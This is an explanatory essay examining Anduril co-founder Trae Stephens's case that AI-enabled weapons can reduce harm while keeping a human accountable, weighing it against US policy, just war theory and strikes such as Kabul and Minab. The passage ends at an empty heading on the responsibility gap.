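# Trae Stephens on autonomous weapons, precision and human accountability

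## Stephens, Anduril and the meaning of "autonomous weapon"

Trae Stephens is an American venture capitalist and the co-founder and executive chairman of Anduril Industries, a private company that makes drones, missiles and military software. He argues that weapons with artificial intelligence (AI) can make war more precise and less deadly, as long as a human stays accountable for the use of lethal force. His argument is part of a wider dispute over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. About 30 countries and many campaign groups want to ban such weapons, but the United States, whose military is among Anduril's largest customers, does not want a ban.

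Stephens grew up in Ohio and was in his last year of high school on 11 September 2001. He recalled in *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, a mid-2026 interview in the magazine Arena, that the attacks turned him from journalism towards national service. After studying Arabic he worked in US intelligence as a computational linguist, then became an early employee of Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies. He later moved to Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, where he is still a partner. After the 2016 election he led the Defense Department part of Donald Trump's transition team. In 2017 he founded Anduril with Brian Schimpf, Joe Chen, Matt Grimm and Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus Rift virtual-reality headset.

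He therefore has a large financial interest in the weapons he defends, both as a founder of Anduril and as a partner in the fund that first invested in it. Anduril's revenue more than doubled in 2025, to $2.2 billion. Investors valued the company at $61 billion in May 2026. By October an employee share sale valued it at about $90 billion, a figure Anduril confirmed to CNBC, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026). Stephens became a billionaire on paper after an earlier funding round, in June 2025. His financial interest is a good reason to check his factual claims with people who do not sell weapons, though it does not make his argument wrong.

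### What Anduril makes

The argument is mostly about four products, and each divides the work between person and machine differently.

Lattice is the software that connects the others. It combines the feeds from cameras, radars and other sensors, picks out objects of interest and sends an operator's orders to the machines on the network. Anduril first used it on surveillance towers along the US–Mexico border. Stephens told Arena that no single kind of sensor can do the towers' job, so the system fuses several data streams to separate signal from noise. The operator looks at the combined picture and decides what to do. A version of Lattice can also fly an aircraft or a missile, doing some of the work that a pilot would otherwise do.

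Altius is a family of small fixed-wing drones that crews launch from tubes on ground vehicles, helicopters or transport planes. The nose can carry different payloads. With a warhead, as in the Altius-700M, the drone becomes a loitering munition, which waits over an area and can then destroy a target by crashing into it. A person decides to launch it. Who picks the target after that depends on the software, the radio link and the unit's orders, not on the airframe.

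Fury is an uncrewed fighter aircraft for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which pairs uncrewed aircraft with crewed jets. In the mid-2026 interview Stephens described the human pilot as "a command and control operator" who assigns missions to two, five, ten or even twenty aircraft. Each one, he said, has enough autonomy to carry out its mission without remote control, and sends back whatever the pilot needs for further decisions. His sample order was "go out and find me the thing and shoot at it". This leaves open whether "the thing" is a particular enemy plane that the pilot has already singled out, in which case a person has chosen the target, or any enemy plane in a patch of sky, in which case the aircraft chooses.

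Barracuda is a family of low-cost cruise missiles. The surface-launched Barracuda-500M has a range of over 500 nautical miles and carries a 100-pound munition, according to Army Times (2026). People ordinarily choose a cruise missile's target before launch, and the missile then flies to it. The Aviationist (2026) reported that the Army's version can be fitted with optional Lattice flight autonomy, which Anduril says will help against "large target sets in contested environments". It is unclear from that description whether a missile with this option would itself choose among the targets.

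Stephens told Arena that Anduril will produce 7,000 Barracuda-500s in 2027, about ten times the yearly output of Patriot interceptors or Tomahawk cruise missiles. This is an ambitious plan. The Army has agreed to take at least 1,000 surface-launched missiles a year for three years. Under a larger framework agreement for air-launched versions, the Defense Department intends to buy up to 8,000 missiles a year, divided among variants and manufacturers, Airforce Technology (2026) reported. Programme plans for this class of air-launched missile include 28,000 deliveries over the first five years, an average of 5,600 a year, but Congress has yet to approve all the money. Anduril says it aims to reach a production rate in the "high single-digit thousands" a year by the end of 2026, which is consistent with Stephens's figure.

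### Autonomous, AI-enabled, and the loop

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for some task, such as navigation or recognising targets, whether or not it selects targets itself. The two categories overlap only partly, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

Some autonomous weapons contain nothing that a software engineer today would call AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote US policy on the subject, gave Schneider the standard example in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. When too many arrive at once for the crew to handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that finds and shoots at them by fixed rules. Horowitz said around 40 militaries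 have used autonomous systems of some kind since the early 1980s. Weapons that are AI-enabled but not autonomous are just as common. For example, a drone may use AI to steer through jamming while its pilot still chooses what it hits.

The difference matters for judging Stephens's case. Evidence that AI helps a missile land where a person aimed it supports the use of AI-enabled weapons, but does little to show whether software should do the aiming.

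The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on what the term means as a current problem for US policy. The usual shorthand describes a person's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person approves each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises the system and can stop it, but does not approve each attack. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene.

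A single loitering munition can work in all three ways. Suppose a commander has a report of enemy tanks on a ten-kilometre stretch of road and orders a crew to launch one munition over it. The munition carries a camera and an image classifier, which is software trained on pictures to tell tanks from other objects. Horowitz described a design much like this, in which the weapon flies to an area, switches on its seeker and compares one image after another with its training until something matches.

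With the operator in the loop, the munition circles until the classifier finds a match, then sends the operator the picture and keeps circling. It attacks only if the operator approves. The operator may notice things the classifier wasn't trained to recognize, such as that the tank has burnt out and villagers are stripping it for parts. This requires a working radio link and a person's full attention. If the enemy jams the link, the munition cannot receive approval and so cannot attack.

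If the operator is on the loop, the same match starts the attack. The operator sees the same picture and has perhaps fifteen seconds to call the munition off. If the operator does nothing, the munition hits the tank and anyone near it. An operator watching one munition may well spot the villagers in time, but one watching twenty is probably less likely to. If the link drops during the dive, the operator can no longer stop the attack, and it will continue unless the designers have made the munition break off by itself.

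When the crew are out of the loop, they make their last decision at launch, when they choose the road, the hours during which the munition may search and the kind of vehicle it may strike. What happens after that depends on the classifier and on how well the crew foresaw what would be on that road. The main military attraction is that jamming no longer protects the tank, but this also means that it no longer protects the villagers.

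All three arrangements use the same airframe, camera and warhead. They differ in when a person makes the last decision, and therefore in how much that person knows when making it. In each case somebody ordered the launch, and a court or a superior officer could question that person. Whether that is enough for accountability is a separate dispute.

The choice of target can pass from a person to software in mid-flight. Russian jamming often cuts off Ukrainian drone pilots in the last kilometre before a target, and some Ukrainian drones can now finish the attack alone, Horowitz told Schneider. A person still chose the target if the pilot had already singled out a vehicle, but the software chooses it if the drone searches for something that matches its stored library of permitted targets.

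### What US policy requires

The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest text found for this report dates from January 2023, and the department ordered an update in June 2026. The directive's central standard requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

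The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though readers often think it does. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and the directive sets out how officials may approve such weapons. A person can exercise the required judgment earlier, by assessing the situation and deciding to send the weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise told Congress that the standard does not mean that a human is in the loop. The word "appropriate" does not set a minimum either. In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning can change with the weapon, the setting and even the function. For a ship's gun facing a salvo of missiles, for example, the judgment might consist of turning the gun on.

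The directive also requires developers to test a weapon realistically against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. At both stages, the officials check the legal review and whether the design allows for human judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the officials' review when the military need is urgent, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

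Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems like the Phalanx that defend ships and bases against sudden attack, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service equates this class with a human in the loop, but the directive does not require an operator to approve each attack. A specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks, though not a particular model of tank.

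The example of the road can fall on either side of that line. If the crew have identified one column of tanks and launch so that the seeker should find only that column, the munition can count as semi-autonomous even with no radio link after launch. If they send the same munition to hit any tank it meets along the ten kilometres, it is autonomous. The munition also loses the exemption if its designers gave it an autonomous mode, however the crew plan to use it. Stephens's sample order to a Fury is ambiguous in the same way, and his description of the aircraft is not precise enough to show which category it belongs in.

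Horowitz added that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the duties of the person who uses one in battle come mostly from the law of war and the military's own rules on the use of force. Those duties apply to a bow and arrow as much as to a drone. Both critics and defenders of the directive tend to miss this distinction.

### The rules behind the rules

Much of that law has a moral counterpart in just war theory, a tradition of reasoning about when and how war may be fought. Two of its rules on how to fight come up often in arguments about autonomous weapons. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Proportionality requires that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain.

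The two rules require different kinds of judgment. Discrimination depends partly on recognizing whether the vehicle on the road is an enemy tank and whether it is still in use. A good classifier could help with the first, and might do better than a tired soldier. If the answer to both is yes, the next question is proportionality. Destroying a tank that is about to shell a town may justify a risk to the people in a nearby farmhouse that destroying a tank waiting for repairs would not. Someone has to know what the tank is for and what destroying it would achieve, which a picture of the tank does not show.

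US commanders and operators have the legal duty to meet both requirements, whatever weapon they use. With a human in the loop, they can weigh the risk to the farmhouse when they see it. Otherwise, they must weigh it before launch by guessing who will be near the road an hour later.

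## The argument that more precise weapons do less harm

Stephens gives three reasons why better weapons can do less harm. He argues that machines can take over jobs that endanger soldiers, that guided weapons spare civilians whom unguided shells would kill, and that cheap, accurate weapons deter attacks, so fewer wars start. He also says that weapons have become more accurate and less destructive since 1945. Most of this comes from a February 2023 conversation with the journalist Kara Swisher, which appears in full as On with Kara Swisher's *Welcome to AI Warfare* and in part as Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare*. He made the claim about weapons since 1945 in a later interview, Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*.

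### Soldiers, shells and the bomb

Stephens told Swisher that Anduril's staff call the jobs they want machines to do "dull, dirty, dangerous". He used "dirty" for tasks such as cleaning up toxic waste, but also for work that harms people's mental health or puts them in a position to make decisions "that you don't want them making". It is unclear which decisions he meant. He pointed out that a Predator drone still needs a person with a joystick, so a military that wants more drones in the air needs more pilots. He would rather have one "mission manager" direct many machines, each cheap enough to lose.

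This is his least controversial claim. If an uncrewed Fury flies ahead of a crewed jet, the enemy's first missile may destroy a machine instead of killing a pilot. But this mostly protects the soldiers of the side that owns the machines, so the argument that these weapons do less harm to civilians needs separate support.

Stephens compared Anduril's Altius drone with the "dumb artillery" then in use in Ukraine, which he said was cratering farmland and killing civilians. An Altius operator can look at the target through the drone's camera and switch the drone from scouting to attacking only when the target is clearly the enemy.

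Guidance can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed to destroy a target. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half of all rounds land. If misses follow the same bell curve in every direction, the chance that a round lands within a distance R of the aim point is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). As an invented example, suppose a crew must land a shell within 10 metres of an enemy mortar to destroy it. With a CEP of 100 metres, each shell has about a 0.7% chance, so the crew must fire 100 shells for an even chance of success, and about half of them land more than 100 metres from the mortar. With a CEP of 5 metres, a single guided round has a 94% chance.

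Militaries could make this gain long before modern AI. A guest on Lawfare's podcast described a narrow bridge in North Vietnam that American pilots attacked repeatedly, losing many aircraft. Laser-guided bombs finally brought it down in 1972.

Accuracy protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them, though. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other type of weapon. Many of these drones carry a camera, so the pilot can see the target almost until impact. A UN commission of inquiry concluded later that year that Russian forces in the Kherson region had used drones to attack civilians on purpose.

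Stephens presents guided weapons as part of a long decline in destructiveness. He told Sourcery that weapons grew more lethal throughout human history until the atomic bomb, when humanity decided "I don't think we want to do this" and began to climb "back down the ladder". The dates do not fit this account well, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1961 that was over 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. He is closer to the truth about accuracy. As missiles became more accurate, planners could destroy the same target with a smaller warhead, and the total explosive power of the US nuclear arsenal has fallen steeply since about 1960. But accurate weapons have not replaced the large ones, which still exist.

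Stephens connects this argument to just war theory, which he traces to Saint Augustine. In the Sourcery interview he named two of its principles, discrimination and just cause, and explained them as questions about how good the information is and whether an attack will solve the problem. Accurate weapons help with discrimination, and a smaller blast helps with proportionality. But just cause traditionally concerns whether a country has a good enough reason to fight at all, such as defending itself against an invasion, and that doesn't depend on how accurate its weapons are.

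### Two strikes in Kabul

Stephens's example of an ethical strike was the killing of Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Kabul on 31 July 2022. He told Swisher that a "Ginsu missile" with no explosive killed Zawahiri and injured nobody else. US officials said that a drone fired two Hellfire missiles at Zawahiri on the balcony of a house, and that family members elsewhere in the house were unharmed. Press reports identified the missile as the R9X, a Hellfire with blades instead of an explosive warhead. Intelligence analysts had spent months studying the house and Zawahiri's habits.

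Eleven months earlier, on 29 August 2021, another US drone fired a Hellfire at a Toyota in the same city. The military had followed the car for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing an Islamic State attack on Kabul airport, where the US was evacuating people. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile hit the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous", but within three weeks the Pentagon admitted it had been a mistake.

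Both missiles hit what their crews aimed at, but the Americans were right about who was there only in 2022. A less destructive weapon can limit the harm from a mistake. A missile without explosive might have saved some of the children around Ahmadi's car, although it would still have been aimed at an innocent man.

Mistakes of this kind were common in at least one other guided bombing campaign. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq and interviewed witnesses. They found that one in five strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead had been near a real Islamic State target, but Khan and Gopal attributed many other deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence. Their sample covers only part of one war, and it does not show how many civilians unguided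 bombs would have killed in the same places.

Stephens's example also has little to do with autonomy. People chose the target in both Kabul strikes, and Stephens told Swisher that he wanted a human in the loop for such decisions. At most, the Zawahiri strike supports the case for accurate weapons with a well-informed person in charge.

### Can software choose better targets?

An AI-enabled weapon can hit a chosen point more reliably, especially when jamming cuts it off from its pilot or satellite signal. Software may also improve the choice of target, but this is much less certain.

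The best-known American attempt is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Air Force Times reported Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then, but a Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them.

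In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, said that automatic target recognition had not been successful when the Pentagon tried to put such software on the drones themselves. The algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, but engineers struggled to fit them to many different kinds of drone. Manson had also heard the argument that errors matter less at sea, where a military could declare an area of ocean a war zone and give civilian ships time to leave. That is a plausible use for an autonomous weapon, but clearing the area would protect civilians more than the software would.

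Software sometimes detects things that people miss. Manson said that in trials in Afghanistan, Maven began to pick up people whom human screeners had not noticed. What happens next depends on what the military knows about those people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case in Barisha, Syria, during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the Americans watching the area had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who survived. He said he was a farm labourer on his way home with them. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, people misjudged who was in the vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

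Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots might one day obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A soldier who waits to be sure of a target may be killed, while a robot can hold its fire because losing it costs only money. A robot also has no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. To keep a robot within the law, he proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned attack against coded rules and blocks any attack that breaks them.

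The point about waiting strengthens Stephens's argument because it links soldiers' safety to civilians' safety. An operator whose life is not at risk has more time to check the target again. But this extra time comes from keeping the soldier out of danger, which a remotely piloted drone does without autonomy.

Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, replied that the ethical governor is only as good as the information it gets. The law defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, so a programmer has no pattern for the software to match, and no sensor measures whether an attack is proportionate. Human Rights Watch added in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that emotions also restrain soldiers, since compassion can stop someone from shooting a child. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, and a modern classifier can distinguish a rifle from a rake in good light, but it still cannot determine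 from a picture whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep.

Combat data could help settle this, but Arkin, Stephens and their critics cite none that compares autonomous with human targeting. A fair comparison would need similar targets in similar conditions, with a count of the people wrongly killed and the attacks rightly called off under each method. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Maven because, as Shabibi notes, the number of strikes it assisted in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

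### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children, but the counts differ. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 children had died, while The Decoder put the number at about 120. An early Gizmodo report, *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, gave a total of at least 175 deaths. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults.

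The main cause seems to have been old information. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the preliminary findings, reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building as a military target in data it passed to the headquarters running the war. A fence had separated the building from the neighbouring military base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers near the school were gone and that it had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. According to The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data.

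The role of AI is more disputed. In Iran, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. Palantir, not Anduril, makes it. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggested which unit should strike a target, and with which munition. Maven is therefore AI-enabled software that helps people plan attacks, and a Tomahawk that flies to a building someone has already chosen is not an autonomous weapon.

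An unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor, for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), that AI-supported systems in the war had largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up. These accounts can all be true, because software can work as designed while a military relies on it for checks it was never able to make.

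The public has little official information to judge by. Egypt Independent reported that investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the later delay on failures going back years. As of July, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, according to Associated Press (2026). The Pentagon still had not released its review on 20 September, when IBTimes UK described its contents.

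If the reported causes are right, the missiles at Minab accurately hit a wrongly chosen target, as in the 2021 Kabul mistake but on a much larger scale. The war's speed may have made the mistake harder to catch, since US and Israeli forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking each target took two hours, an invented figure, checking 1,000 would take 2,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 250 analysts. But speed doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the building had visibly been a school for about a decade.

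Better software might have prevented the strike. A program that compared new satellite images with old ones could have flagged the painted walls and the sports field, and one that searched across databases could have found the analyst's note. Using AI to check targets like this is probably the most promising way for it to reduce civilian deaths, and it doesn't require letting weapons choose their own targets.

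### More strikes, and the deterrence reply

Even if each attack does less harm, a military that attacks more often can do more harm in total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an air force carries out 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, for 200 deaths. It then gets weapons that halve the deaths per strike, but because they are cheap and put no pilots at risk, it carries out 300 strikes and kills 300 civilians. The new weapons reduce total deaths only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

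More precise weapons may lead to more strikes. Jeff Stern, who has written a book about the Paveway, the first effective smart bomb, told the Carnegie Endowment that the weapon made war more remote, physically and emotionally. Giving machines the jobs Stephens calls "dangerous" could also increase strikes, since a government that risks no pilots has one less reason to hold back. O'Connor reported that strikes in Iran hit 13,000 targets in the first month. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

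It is hard to say how many of those strikes happened only because the tools existed. Without Maven, US commanders might have struck fewer targets, or they might have struck as many with less information. On a U.S. Department of Defense podcast with the scholars Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, one speaker said that the case for precise weapons depends on what the military would have done without them. Drones compare well with saturation bombing, but they may not if the military would otherwise have decided against striking a target near civilians.

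The two effects are difficult to separate in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm from US attacks there increased after Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year, and the number of strikes rose. The increase therefore does not show that Maven made individual strikes more harmful, though it does count against any confident claim that AI had made the campaign as a whole safer for civilians.

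Stephens replies that precise weapons can deter war. He told Swisher that if a country can win on the battlefield accurately and "at very low cost", its enemies may decide not to fight at all. On the All-In podcast in April 2026, according to Shortform (2026), he said that the ultimate purpose of military power is to make challenging American interests unthinkable, not to go to war. In the invented example, a war would cause 300 deaths with the new weapons and 200 with the old ones. If war was otherwise certain, the new weapons would still save lives on average if they prevented more than one war in three.

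Nobody knows whether they would prevent that many. Stephens and Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive who appeared with him on the podcast, argued that US deterrence has been weakening, citing Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. The United States had some of the most accurate weapons in the world throughout that period, so accuracy alone evidently did not deter either. Stephens would probably answer that the weapons were too few and too expensive. He complained to Arena about firing $3 million missiles at $60,000 drones, and said the US had used about 1,000 Tomahawks in the first few weeks of the Iran war.

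His deterrence argument therefore depends more on low cost and large numbers than on precision. A large stock of cheap missiles might well persuade an enemy that the US could keep fighting for months. It would also make starting a war easier for a president, and the enemy can buy cheap missiles too.

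## Who answers for lethal force, and how his position has changed

Large numbers of cheap weapons leave fewer people in charge of each one, which raises the worry about who is responsible. Stephens addressed this most clearly in February 2023, when Swisher asked whether a person or the AI decides what an Altius drone attacks. "You want a human in the loop on these decisions," he replied, in the exchange Intelligencer printed. He added that Anduril's technology helps people make the right decisions, so that there is an "accountable, responsible party in the loop" whenever a decision could be lethal.

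This could mean that a person approves each attack, or only that a person answers for the result, even if that person approved nothing more specific than the mission. Under the second reading, the munition searching the road for tanks would be allowed to attack even after its crew loses contact with it, because somebody ordered the launch.

The context favours the stricter meaning. Swisher had asked about one drone, and Stephens had just described an operator who looks at the target through the drone's camera before turning the drone into a weapon. He also told her that human judgment is "incredibly important" and that Anduril doesn't want to remove it.

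But his reason better supports the looser meaning. When Swisher suggested that human judgment might be just as flawed as a machine's, Stephens said that people want someone to be responsible. He did not claim that people choose targets more accurately. Others can hold humans responsible for their mistakes, he said, but if a machine makes one, "who do you blame for the mistake?" This argument is about what happens after an attack, when a court can blame an officer for launching a weapon carelessly whether or not the officer approved its final dive. The need for someone to blame therefore does not by itself require a human in the loop.

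### What he has said, and what Anduril has sold

In its first years Anduril sold surveillance towers, scouting drones and a small drone that rams other drones. It announced its first explosive weapon, the Altius loitering munition, in autumn 2022. Stephens was reluctant to call it the company's first weapon, and told Swisher that plenty of weapons don't explode. Still, the question of who approves a deadly attack became much more pressing for Anduril after Altius.

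The idea of a "mission manager" who directs many machines already appeared in the Swisher interview. When Swisher asked whether the goal was to remove people as much as possible, Stephens said it was "optimizing people differently". He described Lattice as helping the system make decisions about its data, with a human "guiding that interaction over time", a looser role than approving each attack. Both sides of the tension in his position therefore appear in the same interview, so it does not come from a later change of mind.

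Anduril's products then became more autonomous. In September 2023 it bought Blue Force Technologies, which had been designing Fury, and in April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*, Stephens called this aircraft "essentially an autonomous fighter plane". He dated the contract award to "this past April", so the interview probably took place later in 2024.

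In 2025 he talked about autonomy mainly as a moral good and as the future of war. The Generalist's *How Anduril Is Reimagining the Defense Industry* (2025), a podcast episode from 20 May, has a chapter of about three minutes on just war theory and how it guides Anduril, but none on human control. On the Shawn Ryan Show that October, he predicted a gradual shift towards autonomous operations on the battlefield and said the war in Ukraine already showed it, according to Shortform's summary, *#245 Trae Stephens* (2025). According to the same summary, he also connected precise, autonomous technology with the sanctity of life. None of this contradicts what he told Swisher, since a person could still approve every attack even if machines did most of the flying and searching.

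In a mid-2026 interview, Arena asked Stephens about the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which was partly about whether the military could use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. Stephens said that there were misunderstandings on both sides and that the two needed to rebuild trust. He did not say what limits he would put on such weapons himself.

What Anduril sells has therefore clearly changed, but the record does not clearly show that Stephens's beliefs have. There is too little evidence to tell whether he ever meant that a person must approve each attack, and so whether he has abandoned that position.

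### One pilot and twenty aircraft

His account of Fury, an uncrewed aircraft, is the best test of what his principle allows. He told Arena that fighter planes no longer really dogfight, and that air combat depends on seeing and shooting the enemy first. Up to twenty of the uncrewed aircraft per pilot would therefore fly ahead to find an enemy and shoot at it before the pilot's expensive jet comes within range. Stephens did not describe a step at which the pilot approves a shot.

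The pilot would know only what the aircraft send back, and with twenty aircraft, software has to choose most of what the pilot sees. If the software labels a radar contact as a bomber and omits that it is climbing along an airline route, the pilot may never learn that there was a reason to question the label.

Whether the pilot could approve each shot depends on how often requests arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each aircraft sends a request to fire at random times, once every ten minutes on average, and that the pilot needs 30 seconds to check each one. Let ρ be the share of the pilot's time spent checking. Under a standard result from queueing theory, a request waits an average of 30 × ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) seconds before the pilot starts checking it.

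With five aircraft, checking takes a quarter of the pilot's time and the average wait is 5 seconds. The average wait rises to 15 seconds with ten aircraft and 135 seconds with eighteen. In 135 seconds, two aircraft flying toward each other at 500 knots each would close by more than 37 nautical miles. With twenty, requests arrive as fast as the pilot can check them, and the backlog tends to keep growing. These figures assume that the pilot does nothing but check requests and isn't also flying the jet.

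A Fury would run out of missiles after a few such requests. If each carries two, twenty aircraft can fire at most 40 times in a mission. A pilot on a slow patrol over open sea could probably approve each shot, so twenty aircraft do not rule out a human in the loop. In a large air battle, however, most of the 40 decisions might come within a few minutes. The pilot would then have to approve requests with hardly a glance, let the aircraft fire on their own, or miss many chances to fire.

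Stopping an attack is harder still. The pilot can call off an aircraft while the radio link works, but the enemy will try to jam the link. Once a modern air-to-air missile switches on its own radar near the target, the pilot usually cannot call it back.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told the Associated Press in May 2024 that there would always be human oversight when such aircraft use weapons. The commitment is useful, but "oversight" is as open to interpretation as Stephens's "accountable, responsible party". Oversight could mean approving each shot or watching twenty aircraft on a screen.

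Anduril's Dive-XL, which Stephens described to Arena as a school-bus-size autonomous submarine, raises the problem more sharply. He said it could carry torpedoes, or sensors for finding mines and other submarines. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and messages sent by sound are slow and can give away the submarine's position. If an operator had to approve each torpedo, the submarine would often have to come near the surface first. Stephens did not say who would decide when it fires. If navies want to use armed submarines like this at depth and far from other ships, a person will probably have to make the last decision about firing before the submarines dive.

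So a person can answer for what a Fury or a Dive-XL does in all of these cases, but can approve each attack in only some of them. If Stephens accepts the full range of missions he describes, his principle can require only that a person answer for what the weapon does, not that a person approve each attack.

### Luckey and Brose

Palmer Luckey, Stephens's co-founder, focuses on results rather than on who is to blame. On Fox News Sunday in December 2025, he said that decisions about life and death are too morally serious "to not apply the best technology available to you", whether that is AI or anything else. Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* reports that he also said there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it allows a country to say that it never lets a robot decide who dies. The headline is somewhat stronger than the quotation,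 because Luckey's test was which method kills the fewest bystanders, but he was clearly unwilling to rule out letting a machine decide.

Luckey has made the same point about landmines. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, from August 2026, quotes him as saying there is no moral high ground in a mine that can't tell a bus full of schoolchildren from Russian armour. The comparison works well against anyone who accepts ordinary mines but objects to smarter ones. An ordinary mine already explodes without a person's approval, and the soldier who buried it may have left years ago. If an army is going to mine a road, it is better to use mines that can recognize a bus.

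However, the landmine example compares an autonomous weapon with something close to the worst alternative. An army could also watch the road with a drone and have an operator approve each attack, and the example does not show that an autonomous weapon would do better than that. It also does little to establish who would answer for a smart mine that blew up the bus anyway.

If software proved more accurate than a person and there were no time to get a person's approval, Luckey's reasoning would favour using the software. Stephens's would forbid it if he meant that a person must approve each attack, but allow it if he meant that somebody must answer for the result. It is therefore unclear whether the two founders disagree about policy or only about which argument to make first.

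Christian Brose, Anduril's president and chief strategy officer, discussed the ethical constraints on autonomous warfare with the columnist Ross Douthat in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (Douthat, 2026), published by the New York Times on 28 May 2026. In his earlier book, *The Kill Chain* (2020), Brose compared relying on a machine to relying on a subordinate. Commanders learn through training and tests what a soldier can do, then delegate tasks within those limits while remaining in command. He thought they could come to trust machines in much the same way.

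This is a fuller account of delegation than Stephens has given, and it fits Fury well. Its weak point is the one Stephens raised with Swisher. A court martial can convict a soldier who shoots prisoners against orders, but it cannot convict an aircraft, so when a commander delegates to a machine instead of a soldier, one fewer person could be held responsible for the killing.

### The responsibility gap

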